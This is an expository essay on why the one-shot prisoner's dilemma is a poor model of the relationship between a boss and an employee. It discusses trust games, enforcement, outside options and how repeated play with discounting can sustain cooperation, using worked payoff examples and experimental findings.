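# Boss and employee: why the single-round prisoner's dilemma is a poor model, and what repetition and reputation change

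## The prisoner's dilemma and how it was applied to bosses and employees

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, or letting the other down, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if neither does. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have used it since the 1950s as their standard example of conflict between individual and shared interests. Economists and management writers have applied it to employment. A boss can treat and pay an employee fairly or exploit them, and the employee can work well or shirk. Both would rather have fair treatment and good work than exploitation and shirking, but each seems to have an individual incentive to defect. How well this describes a real job is open to dispute, partly because bosses and employees usually deal with each other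 repeatedly.

### The game

Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. There are four possible payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate. P, the punishment, goes to each when both defect, and S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates against a defector. The payoffs can be any numbers that satisfy T > R > P > S, and the usual ones are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

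| A player's own payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Game theorists call such a move dominant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that to reason this way, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, not what the other wants or whether the other is rational.

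The other player faces the same table, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. Knowing this does not help them, because neither player can choose that outcome alone. Each player chooses only a row of the table, and the other player's move determines the column.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting. An outcome in which only one player cooperates is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, and it is the only one in the game. "Equilibrium" here means only that the outcome is stable, and the players may still dislike it.

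The payoffs stand for whatever the players care about, which may not be money. The argument depends only on how each player ranks their own payoffs, so it still holds even if a boss and an employee have very different amounts at stake. For example, the boss's 5 might be a large bonus and the employee's 5 a quiet afternoon.

The game described so far is one-shot, meaning that the players play it once and have no later dealings that depend on what they did. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. A strategy is then a plan for what to do in each round, given everything that happened in the earlier ones. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition that R exceeds the average of T and S. Otherwise the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating throughout. The usual numbers meet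 this condition, since R is 3 and the average of T and S is 2.5.

### The same table in a job

Translating the game into a job means giving each side its two moves:

| | Employee works well | Employee shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Boss treats and pays fairly** | Boss 3, employee 3 | Boss 0, employee 5 |
| **Boss exploits** | Boss 5, employee 0 | Boss 1, employee 1 |

The boss reasons that fair pay is an avoidable cost if the employee will work hard anyway, and wasted if the employee will coast. The employee reasons that extra effort is tiring and unnecessary if the boss will treat them well anyway, and unrewarded if the boss will treat them badly. So the boss exploits, the employee shirks, and they end up in the bottom right-hand cell with 1 each.

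One explanation for this order of payoffs is that a job is an exchange, and exchanges tend to have this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two people who each own a cap and prefer the other's. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, then keeping one's own cap and receiving the other's is worth 4, a swap is worth 3, no trade is worth 1, and giving a cap away for nothing is worth 0. Between an employee and a boss, effort and fair treatment take the place of the caps. The dilemma appears whenever each side has something that the other values more, and neither can make its contribution depend on receiving the other's.

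The two sides can reach the same bad outcome even if only one of them is tempted to spoil a good arrangement. Suppose a boss would prefer to be fair to a hard worker, but would rather exploit a shirker than be taken advantage of. Defecting is no longer dominant for the boss, but it is still dominant for the employee. A boss who knows the employee's payoffs and expects the employee to act on them will expect shirking and respond by exploiting. This version requires a stronger assumption than the symmetric one, because the boss has to know something about the employee.

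### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that had recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. They wanted to know whether real people would play the equilibrium, in which both players defect. In January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play it a hundred times in a row. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Alvin Roth, 1993) gives the stakes, which were in pennies and favoured one player. The two would have earned nothing and 50 cents if both had defected in every round, and 50 cents and a dollar if both had always cooperated. They made 40 cents and 65 cents, more than at the equilibrium but less than with full cooperation.

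Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies. John Nash, the mathematician who had developed the idea of equilibrium, objected that the players could react to each other, so they had played "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate ones. The first experiment on the prisoner's dilemma therefore involved a repeated game.

Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, added the story about prisoners a few months later, when he had to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the usual version today, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a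 minor charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. Eric Rasmusen (2005), who obtained Tucker's handout from him, dates it to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". Writers often credit Tucker with the name "prisoner's dilemma" too, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its earliest known use in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

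### Leibenstein and effort norms

*The prisonersʹ dilemma in the invisible hand*, by the economist Harvey Leibenstein (1982), applied the game to ordinary firms. Leibenstein had argued since 1966 that firms often get much less out of their workers and equipment than they could, for reasons that have little to do with technology. He called this shortfall X-inefficiency and attributed much of it to the employment contract, which fixes pay fairly exactly but leaves effort mostly open. Employees therefore have some choice about how hard to work, and the firm has some choice about working conditions and parts of the wage.

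Amit Jyoti Sen's *Unlocking an organisation's potential* summarises the resulting game as one with three options for each side. Employees can commit themselves fully, work to the standard of their peer group, or suit themselves. The firm can offer the wages and conditions that benefit employees most, go along with the peer-group standard, or keep its cost per unit as low as possible. The logic of the dilemma still holds with these extra options, because each side would rather give as little as it can get away with, whatever the other does. Employees also face a second problem among themselves, since each may want colleagues to work hard and still prefer to coast.

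Leibenstein thought that most firms would avoid the dilemma's outcome by settling on a shared norm of effort. Kathleen Touchstone, in *Interdependent Decisionmaking, Game Theory and Conformity*, cites one such norm from his later work, a fair day's work for a fair day's pay. Under such a norm, both sides do better than in the dilemma but worse than if both committed fully. New employees learn the norm from the people around them, and coworkers may punish those who ignore it.

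Economists often explain conventions with the example of driving on the right, where a driver who breaks the convention alone is likely to crash. An employee who quietly breaks an effort norm gets an easier day, so something else has to sustain the norm. Punishment by coworkers is one candidate, because it makes shirking less attractive. Leibenstein (2018), in *X-Efficiency*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, also relied on habit, arguing that people under mild pressure do not work out their best move each day and change how they work only when the pressure passes some threshold. He therefore resolved the dilemma mainly by dropping the assumption that people always maximise, without depending on the two sides looking ahead to later rounds.

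The entry's example is a 1981 newspaper comparison of two Ford plants, one in Britain and one in Germany, which had the same design and were meant to build the same car with the same number of workers. The German plant produced 50 per cent more cars with 22 per cent less labour. Leibenstein claimed only that different effort norms help to explain the gap, and a comparison of two plants could not support a much stronger claim.

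### The Warwick paper

Earlier applications of the game to work had treated a firm's machinery and organisation as given. In *Reciprocity in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, a University of Warwick working paper, John Cable and Susan Charles (1989) argued that the dilemma can also affect the choice of machinery and organisation. The players are the firm and its workers as a group, and they divide the surplus that comes from particular people and equipment working together over a long period. Each side can cooperate or fight for control. A firm fighting for control might install robots where flexible human labour would be more productive, because robots reduce the workers' bargaining power. Workers fighting for control might slow down or strike. Either way the surplus shrinks, but the side that wins control hopes to make up the loss by taking a larger share.

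Their illustrative payoffs give each side 6 if both cooperate and 5 if both fight. If only one side fights, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3.

Cable and Charles then considered possible ways out of the dilemma. Laws or social disapproval can change the payoffs. People may have absorbed a moral rule of treating others as they would like to be treated. Or each side may care about the other, and they worked out how much caring this would take. If a player gives weight *v* to the other side's payoff and 1 − *v* to their own, and is sure that the other side will cooperate, cooperating is worth 6 and fighting is worth 7(1 − *v*) + 3*v*, or 7 − 4*v*. Cooperating is better once *v* is above a quarter. If the player is sure that the other side will fight, cooperating is worth 3 + 4*v* and fighting is worth 5, so *v* has to be above a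 half. Both sides must care this much. Confidence in the other side is not enough on its own, because with *v* at zero, even a player who is certain of the other's cooperation does better by fighting.

Profit-sharing gives workers a stake in the firm's success and so works a little like caring, but Cable and Charles doubted that it was strong enough. It made up 7.3 per cent of earnings in a sample of West German engineering firms and 2.4 per cent in a comparable British sample. It also did nothing to commit the firm to its workers.

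They preferred to escape the dilemma through reciprocity, in which each side answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. This requires a repeated game. They thought that giving workers a part in decisions could encourage reciprocity. A firm that voluntarily sets up joint decision-making signals that it intends to cooperate, and the signal is stronger if the firm hands over strategic information that it cannot take back. Joint decision-making imposed by law does not signal this intention.

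### Beck's "Employee's Dilemma"

The software developer Kent Beck also treated the problem as one of signals, though far less formally, in *Signaling Cooperation*, a newsletter post subtitled "Employee's Dilemma". Beck's boss can offer good conditions and fair pay, or can squeeze, underpay and bully. The employee can give their best efforts, or can slack and demand raises. Either side may gain in the short run by defecting, if the other puts up with it. But Beck was writing about creative work, where motivation matters a great deal, and thought that the two would meet most of their needs if both cooperated.

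Beck emphasized the difference in power, since the boss can fire the employee but the employee cannot fire the boss. The worst result for the employee is to keep cooperating with a boss who defects, and Beck thought many employers try to bring that about. He argued that responsibility gives the employee a reason to trust the boss. By responsibility he meant "consequences flowing towards power", with the stronger party visibly suffering at least as much as the weaker one. If the company cuts salaries, the boss takes a bigger cut. If the employees' stock options have lost their value, the boss's options get the worst price that any employee received. Beck applied the same rule to programmers, who hold a kind of power over anyone who relies on their code. A programmer who changes shared software should help its users adapt or keep the old version working.

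The post described the prisoner's dilemma as a useful start, while noting that real people talk to each other, play more than once and care about morality. Readers still objected to the comparison, and Beck accepted three of their objections in *Boss/Employee is not Exactly a Prisoners' Dilemma*. The original game is played once, but a manager and an employee have an open-ended, long-term relationship. They can also signal and negotiate, which the game does not allow. Finally, the players know the game's fixed payoffs, while those of a working relationship are vague and may take years to arrive. Beck conceded that the dilemma is "not a great analogy" for the relationship.

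Beck kept the advice he had used the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate. Employees also choose a strategy, which he thought powerful people tend to forget. A manager who wants good work must therefore show employees that it is safe to cooperate, as well as privately deciding to be fair. One old way to show this is to accept consequences that a powerful person could have avoided.

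## Which assumptions of the one-shot game hold in a job

Beck's readers were right that a job differs from the prisoner's dilemma, but some of the differences matter far more than others. The case for defecting is that it brings 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. An assumption can be false of every real job without changing the prediction, as long as correcting it leaves both comparisons unchanged.

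### Differences that leave defection in place

Unlike the players in the original game, bosses and employees can talk to each other. The boss can promise beforehand to be fair, and the employee can promise to work hard. But there is no penalty for making or breaking these promises, so the payoffs stay the same and each side still does better by defecting. The promises also carry little information, since a boss who planned to exploit the employee would make the same promise as a fair one.

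*The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that comes close to this situation. In each group, seven employers and ten workers, most of them students in Zurich, traded over fifteen periods. Their ID numbers changed every period so that nobody could recognise a past partner. An employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 9. Once a worker accepted, the employer chose how much to pay and the worker chose how hard to work, at the same time, and neither had to keep to the agreement. By the end, employers were promising more than 40 points on average and paying fewer than 10. They kept their promises in 11 to 13 per cent of deals, depending on the version of the experiment. Workers put in the requested effort in 7 to 16 per cent of deals, and average effort fell to about 2.

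Talk sometimes seems to do better than this. *The Trust Paradox* (James, 2001), a survey of economists' work on trust, cites a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which Gordon Tullock let the players communicate and found "heavily cooperative play". But Tullock also let them choose their opponents, and a player who broke a promise risked having nobody to play with, so the experiment cannot show that talk alone produced the cooperation.

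Beck's advice to bosses included taking a bigger pay cut than their staff. This signals fairness more believably than a promise because it costs the boss money. In the one-shot game, however, even an employee who fully believed the signal would shirk, because shirking still gives a higher payoff when the boss is fair. The signal works only if the employee already has some reason to reciprocate fairness.

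Beck also accepted that the payoffs of a working relationship are vague and slow to arrive. Vagueness hardly changes the prediction. An employee may not know whether an easy week under a fair boss is worth 4 or 6, but either is more than the 3 for working well. Uncertainty matters only if the order of the payoffs might reverse. Suppose the work might turn out to be so absorbing that doing it well for a fair boss is worth 7 instead of 3. Working well is then the better bet against a fair boss if the chance of this is above a half. The player can also count a payoff that takes years to arrive. But if its arrival depends on how the two treat each other in the meantime, they are no longer playing a one-shot game.

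Most workplaces contain more than two people, which tends to make cooperation harder. In the public goods game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a many-player relative of the prisoner's dilemma, each member of a group can contribute to a pool that grows and is then shared equally. Suppose ten employees share the proceeds of their work, and an extra hour takes 1 from the person who works it and adds 5 to the pool. The group gains, but that person gets back only 0.5, or 0.25 if there are twenty employees. The exception is a benefit that comes only once enough people have contributed. If five colleagues earn a bonus only when all five finish their parts, and four have finished, the fifth decides whether anyone gets it. Defecting is therefore no longer dominant, although people may still not try if they don't expect the others to finish.

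Real effort also comes in degrees, whereas the game offers two moves, but this difference changes very little. The workers in Zurich could choose among nine levels of effort, and each higher level cost them more, so the lowest was always the most profitable for a worker who would not meet the same employer again.

### Differences that can change the outcome

The most important thing missing from the one-shot game is a future. If the two will deal with each other again, an employee who shirks today may lose fair treatment next month, and that loss can outweigh the extra 2 if the relationship is likely enough to last. Onlookers can have a similar effect. Coworkers may shun a colleague who lets the boss down, and recruits may avoid a boss who cheats people. According to James, for social punishment to work, the offender must lose more from it than they gained from the offence. But punishing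 someone usually takes effort or causes unpleasantness, so each onlooker would rather leave it to another.

The payoffs may not have the order the dilemma requires. Suppose an employee who shirks under a fair boss feels guilty enough to take 3 off the payoff. Shirking is then worth 2 and working well is worth 3. Shirking is still the better choice under a boss who exploits. If the boss would feel just as guilty about exploiting a hard worker, the game has two equilibria: both cooperate, or both defect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each player now has to guess what the other will do. With these numbers, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate.

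When the two choose simultaneously, guilt on one side is not enough to produce cooperation, because a person who feels it will still defect if they expect the other to. James warns that explanations of this kind can account for any amount of cooperation by assuming that people like to cooperate. Such explanations need independent evidence that people do.

### When one side moves first

Bosses and employees seldom choose at the same moment. Moving in turn does not produce cooperation in the original game, because an employee who has seen what the boss did still gets more by shirking, and a boss who expects that will exploit the employee. But the order of moves affects who can betray whom. If the boss has to pay in advance, only the employee is still tempted to betray, since the boss can no longer withhold the pay after the work is done, and the employee can decline to start if the pay never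 comes. The economist David Kreps analysed this kind of one-sided dilemma in 1990 as the trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust the other, and the other, if trusted, decides whether to honour or abuse that trust.

Suppose a boss wants a job done that is worth $1,000 to them if the employee does it well and nothing if the employee shirks. The two agree on a wage of $600. The employee would want at least $200 to make up for the effort of doing the job well, and shirking takes no effort.

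| | Boss | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $0 |
| Both keep the bargain | $400 | $400 |
| Boss pays first, employee shirks | −$600 | $600 |
| Employee works first, boss does not pay | $1,000 | −$200 |

If the boss pays first, the employee can shirk and keep $600, or work well and come out $400 ahead. The employee shirks, so a boss who expects this does not hire anyone. If the employee works first, the boss can refuse to pay and keep $1,000, or pay and keep $400. The boss refuses, so an employee who expects this turns the job down. Either way, each side misses a gain of $400.

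Although the bargain is the same in both cases, the employee gains $200 by cheating and the boss gains $600. The prospect of losing $300 worth of later business would therefore keep the employee honest, but not the boss. Going first is also riskier for the boss, who can lose $600 by paying first, while an employee who works first can lose $200.

In the one-sided dilemma, the person who moves first has nothing to gain by betrayal and would willingly trust a partner they expected to be honest. A guilty conscience, a penalty or the prospect of future dealings therefore has to restrain only the person who moves last, which makes this dilemma easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, point out that payments for good performance can turn a problem of mutual trust into this simpler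 one. If the employee performs first and the boss pays afterwards, only the boss has to be trustworthy. Most jobs follow this order for wages, because employees usually receive their pay at the end of the week or month.

Even a single deal can be arranged so that neither side profits from cheating. Kritikos and Tan describe a scheme in which the employer tears a banknote in two and gives the worker one half at the start. Half a banknote is worthless, so a worker who shirks may end up with nothing, and an employer who has received good work saves nothing by keeping the other half. The employer also gains nothing by handing it over, so the scheme still relies on a little goodwill.

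*Trust Versus Rationality* reports that people act quite differently in the trust game, which is one-sided, than in the two-sided prisoner's dilemma, and relates this to morality, etiquette and a sense of social obligation more than to expected gain. If that is right, treating a job as a two-sided dilemma misdescribes how boss and employee think about it, as well as the choices they have.

### What an enforceable wage removes and what it leaves

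If a court will reliably make the boss pay for finished work, the employee who works first in the example can safely take the job. The boss can no longer gain $600 by refusing to pay, and each side gains $400. This protection doesn't help a boss who pays first, because the employee is then the one tempted to cheat. That boss would need an enforceable promise of good work, which is much harder to obtain.

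The law alone doesn't make a wage enforceable. In James's analysis of contracts, the penalty for cheating has to exceed the gain, and the cost of detecting and proving it has to be less than what the deal is worth to the victim. James also notes that the victim may have no incentive to pursue the matter after being cheated. An employee who would have to spend $700 in fees and lost time to recover $600 will probably not try, and a boss who knows this can refuse to pay.

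The penalty also has to be likely enough to deter underpayment. Stansbury (2025), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage*, calculated what chance of detection typical firms would have to expect before they had a financial incentive to pay the legal minimum. In the United States, it was 47 to 83 per cent for detection by the Department of Labor, or 25 per cent for a successful lawsuit. In Britain, it was 44 to 56 per cent. The real chances are substantially lower for many firms. Most firms may still obey the law for other reasons, but many workers' legal right to a wage is weaker than it looks.

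Effort is also hard to enforce by contract, because a boss can often see it without being able to prove it. Fahn and colleagues give the example of a firm that catches a security guard asleep. Without independent evidence, the firm cannot make the guard's pay legally depend on staying awake. An employee whose contract fixes only the wage is therefore free to shirk.

Bartling and colleagues tested this in a second version of their experiment, in which employers had to pay what they had offered and workers could still choose any level of effort. Before trading began, employers saw results from an earlier experiment in which workers either had or had not responded to high wages with hard work. Employers who saw the discouraging results paid 16.5 points on average and got an average effort of 2.3, no better than the 2.5 that similar employers got when their promises were not binding. Those who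 saw the encouraging results paid 33.9 and got 3.7. An effort of 9 would have produced the largest joint gain. Some workers responded to high wages with hard work, which is evidence that people care about returning fair treatment, but others took the money and did the minimum. On average, the extra effort was worth less to employers than the extra wages cost them, and they gradually cut wages.

The boss can also cheat in some ways. Employees work partly for rewards that a contract seldom specifies, such as a promotion, a lighter workload after a deadline or credit for an idea. The employee usually does the work before the boss decides whether to grant them. A court can establish whether wages were paid, but it would struggle to establish whether an employee deserved a promotion that the boss had only hinted at. So even a job with a perfectly secure wage can contain two one-sided dilemmas,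 because the employee can withhold effort and the boss can withhold anything the contract leaves open.

### Quitting and dismissal

The one-shot game requires both players to take part, but no one has to offer or accept a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional prisoner's dilemma, in which either player can stay out and both then get a payoff between P and R, say 2. A player who expects the other to defect gets 2 by staying out and only 1 by defecting, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Instead, the players make no deal, which is better for both than a job in which both defect and worse than one in which both cooperate.

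People who can choose whether to play may still do better than the theory suggests. In experiments by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes, discussed in the encyclopedia, players who could stay out earned more on average than players who had to take part. Cooperators tended to expect others to cooperate too, so they were more willing to play.

Staying out helps only people who have somewhere better to go. For an employee with no savings, or with a visa that depends on the job, leaving might be worth 0.5, which is less than the 1 from mutual defection. A boss who knows this can make the job much worse before the employee will leave. The boss can also be the one with the worse alternative, as when a small firm depends on the only person who understands its accounts and that person has several offers.

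Under the usual rule in the United States, either the boss or the employee can end the job at any time without owing damages, but the employee often has more to lose when it ends. An employee who loses a month's income may be unable to pay the rent, while a large employer with a queue of applicants loses a few days' work. The employee therefore has more reason to keep the boss happy than the reverse.

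Firing an employee does not recover the effort they have already withheld, and quitting does not recover unpaid overtime, so these threats can deter betrayal only if the relationship is worth continuing. If a boss can immediately find an equally good replacement at the same wage, and the employee can immediately find an equally good job, neither loses anything when they part. Apart from any damage to their reputations, they are then in much the same position as two people playing a one-shot game, even if they have worked together for years.

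### When the one-shot model is valid

The one-shot prediction holds when the person who moves last gains more from betrayal than they expect to lose by it in total. The possible losses are the value of later dealings with the same person, the harm from other people finding out, the legal penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and guilt. The prediction can hold even when none of these is zero. When the moves are simultaneous, the gain has to exceed the expected losses for both players.

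The possibility of meeting again does not by itself rule out the one-shot game, because the chance may be too small to affect what people do. *How We Frame Negotiations Matters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to teaching the one-shot game on the grounds that "there are no one-shot games in life". That may be nearly true if taken literally, but a 1 per cent chance of meeting someone again would do little to deter a person from keeping $600 that belongs to them.

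The two sides may also disagree about which game they are in. Schneier (2013), in *One-Shot vs. Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, discusses a post by Aleatha Parker-Wood, who argued that many social problems arise between people who think they will have to live with the consequences of their behaviour and people who think they won't. Either group can be wrong. Parker-Wood's example was a chief executive who can earn enough to retire at once and may therefore not care that nobody will hire them again. One reader replied that taking as much money as possible allows the executive to leave, so the choice to defect itself makes the game one-shot. Another pointed out that a retired executive still has to face friends, family and business associates.

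Parker-Wood's argument has no data behind it, but it identifies a gap in the usual prediction. An employee might work through several weekends in the hope of a promotion, under a manager who has secretly accepted a job elsewhere. The employee is cooperating sensibly in what they take to be a long relationship, but the manager has no such relationship to protect. The manager therefore exploits the employee, whereas the one-shot model predicts that both will defect.

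A day labourer whom a stranger hires on a street corner comes close to meeting the conditions of the one-shot game. The labourer works first, so the employer is the one tempted to cheat. If the wage is $150 and an employer who doesn't pay has a one in twenty chance of eventually having to pay three times that amount, the expected penalty is $22.50, far less than the wage he saves by driving away. Non-payment is a familiar problem in this kind of work. The labourer may still accept the job, because going home with nothing is worse than taking the risk. The model fits less well if the employer needs workers from the same corner next week, since the labourers there can warn each other.

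An employee in their last week has little more to gain from the boss and can no longer lose the job by shirking. They may still need a reference, or not want to leave a mess for colleagues they like. Bartling and colleagues found a clear effect of an approaching end in a version of their experiment where wages were binding and partners could recognise each other. Where employers had started out optimistic, effort stayed high for about ten periods and fell in the last five. When they extended the game to 25 periods, effort stayed high for about ten periods longer and fell only near the new end. Only two groups played the longer game, but the later drop suggests that workers were responding to the approaching end and not simply getting tired.

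When a firm is about to close, the owner and employees no longer have a future together, and the employees may also lose their legal protection, because an insolvent firm may be unable to pay wages even if a court orders it to. If only the owner knows about the closure, the employees may keep working for a month because they expect their jobs to continue. An owner who plans to start another business in the same town has more to lose by letting them do this than one who plans to retire.

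Whether an anonymous online task is a one-shot game depends partly on the platform's rules. The two parties may know each other only by username, exchange a few dollars and never deal with each other again. The person who posted the task usually moves last and can reject good work to avoid paying for it. If people can open a new account whenever they like, the game may well be one-shot. But many platforms hold the payment in advance or publish ratings. When every future worker can see how an employer treated the last one, the employer may have a reason to pay fairly even without expecting to hire the same person again. Experimenters have used such tasks to study how an employer's reputation affects workers' choices.

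## What changes when the same boss and employee keep meeting

An employee who will have the same boss next month can lose that boss's future cooperation by shirking today. If both sides follow a trigger strategy, each cooperates until the other defects, then withdraws cooperation. In the harshest version, called grim trigger, they never cooperate again.

How well this threat works depends on how much the two care about later months. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives next month's payoff compared with this month's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 if it comes next month and 2.43 the month after.

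With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an employee who keeps working well for a fair boss gets 3 every month. The total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An employee who shirks gets 5 this month and 1 in every later month, because the boss starts exploiting and the employee's best reply is to keep shirking. That total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Working well is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more. For other payoffs, the condition is:

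δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

An employee who shirks gains T − R once, then loses R − P every month after. Both are 2 here, so shirking no longer leaves the employee better off once all the later months together matter as much as the present one, which happens at δ = 1/2. The same calculation applies to the boss, and to the firm and the workers in Cable and Charles's example, whose payoffs of 7, 6, 5 and 3 also happen to give a threshold of 1/2.

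The threat to stop cooperating for good is believable because neither side has to sacrifice anything to carry it out. Once each expects the other to do so, the boss does best by exploiting the employee, and the employee does best by shirking.

### The chance that the job continues

In a job, δ combines patience with the chance that the job will last another month. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), 3.3 per cent of American jobs outside farming ended in September 2026, counting quits, layoffs, dismissals, retirements and other departures, so the average chance of continuing was about 0.967. If a person values next month's payoff at 99 per cent of this month's, δ is 0.967 × 0.99, or about 0.957, far above 1/2. The same calculation gives 0.929 for hotels and restaurants, where 6.2 per cent of jobs ended that month, and 0.976 for government,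 where 1.4 per cent did.

The two sides may have different values of δ, because employees can largely foresee when they will quit and a boss cannot. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) gives the October rates as 2.1 per cent for quits and 1 per cent for layoffs and dismissals. An employee who has no plans to leave needs to worry mainly about layoffs and dismissals, while the boss has to allow for quits as well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count transfers within the same location, so the official rate misses employees who move to another manager's team, even though their game with the first manager is over.

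A layoff rumour lowers δ. If an employee comes to believe that every month brings an extra 50 per cent chance of losing the job, δ falls from 0.957 to about 0.48, and the employee does better by shirking. This example is extreme, and it assumes that the danger never passes. If the firm is going to announce its layoffs this month and then stop, an employee who survives will have a long future with the boss, so with these payoffs working well is the better choice unless the chance of being laid off is more than about 95 per cent.

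Smaller risks matter more when the boss is slow to notice shirking. The calculations so far assume that the boss reacts within a month. If an employee can shirk until an annual review, the relevant weight is the one on payoffs a year away. That is 0.957 to the twelfth power, or about 0.59, which is only just above the threshold. If the employee also expects the firm to lay off a fifth of its staff every year, the weight drops to about 0.47 and the threat no longer deters shirking. In hotels and restaurants the yearly weight is about 0.41 even without a layoff rumour. A manager who checks the work more often can therefore make cooperation possible without changing anyone's pay or patience.

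### The cost of a break-up

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that the two stay together after a betrayal and make each other miserable. If they part instead, each falls back on an outside option, such as another job or a replacement worker. Its value per month, O, takes the place of P:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − O)

| Monthly payoff after a break-up (O) | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
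| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.00 |

A player with a better outside option loses less from a break-up. If a boss can hire an equally good replacement at no cost, and the replacement knows nothing of what happened to the last employee, then O equals R. The threshold is then 1, which no boss reaches, because there is always some chance that a job will end. Repetition alone therefore no longer restrains the boss, who can take 5 this month and return to 3 with a new employee the next. The boss gains even more by exploiting the replacement too.

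The employee's threshold can be far below the boss's. An employee who would get only 0.5 a month after dismissal has a reason to work well even at a δ of 0.45, but that doesn't give a boss who can easily replace them a reason to be fair. An employee who understands this will expect exploitation, and so has no reason to work well either.

A fairly modest hiring cost can restore the boss's incentive to be fair. Suppose replacing someone costs the boss K, payable next month. Exploiting the current employee brings an extra 2 now and costs δK, so at δ = 0.957 the boss does better to be fair if K is above about 2.1. A month with a fair boss and a hard worker is worth 3 to the boss, so this threshold is about three weeks of ordinary gains. Advertising the job, training the newcomer and leaving the post empty for a while can easily cost that much in skilled work, but perhaps not in a job anyone could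 learn in a morning.

Fahn and colleagues point out that an agreement no court enforces can hold only if at least one side earns more inside the relationship than outside it. Economists call this excess a rent. In the simple game here, both sides need a rent because both are tempted to break the agreement. Bonuses and high wages, however, can move rents and temptations from one side to the other.

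### Needing to expect cooperation

A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible, but does not guarantee it. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each player has to choose between the trigger strategy and defecting every month. The totals over the whole relationship are:

| A player's own total | Other follows the trigger strategy | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player follows the trigger strategy** | 30 | 9 |
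| **Player always defects** | 14 | 10 |

Two trigger players get 3 each per month, for a total of 30 each over ten months. A trigger player who meets a constant defector gets 0 in the first month and 1 in each later month, for a total of 9. The defector gets 5 in the first month and 1 in each later month, for a total of 14. Two constant defectors get 10 each.

Defecting is no longer dominant. The best reply to the trigger strategy is the trigger strategy, which earns 30 rather than 14, and the best reply to constant defection is constant defection, which earns 10 rather than 9. This is a stag hunt, in which each player cooperates only if they expect the other to. Two people who would feel guilty about betraying each other also face a stag hunt, but here neither player needs a conscience.

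At δ = 0.9, playing the trigger strategy instead of always defecting lowers a player's total by 1 if the other side always defects and raises it by 16 if the other side also plays trigger. The trigger strategy therefore has the higher expected total if the chance of meeting another trigger player is more than 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common test for stag hunts, in which a player with no idea what the other will do treats both moves as equally likely. The trigger strategy passes this test easily at δ = 0.9 but only breaks even at δ = 0.6, where the four totals are 7.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 2.5. For values between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who treats both moves as equally likely does better by always defecting.

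The encyclopedia also mentions a more cautious rule of choosing the move with the best worst case. A player who follows it always defects, however large the reward for mutual trust, because the worst payoff from defecting is 10 and the worst from cooperating is 9. The rule makes more sense against an enemy than against a boss who would also gain from mutual trust. Still, someone who has just left a bad employer might follow a similar rule for a while, and a boss who mistakes that caution for laziness will confirm the employee's fears.

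### What else repetition permits

A real boss and employee have many more than two strategies, and so a great many possible equilibria. The folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes how many. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can secure 1 a month by always defecting. If some pattern of moves would give each player an average of more than 1 a month, and the players are patient enough, then some equilibrium produces those averages or comes as close to them as one likes. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are, because a player who expects the other always to defect can't gain by cooperating.

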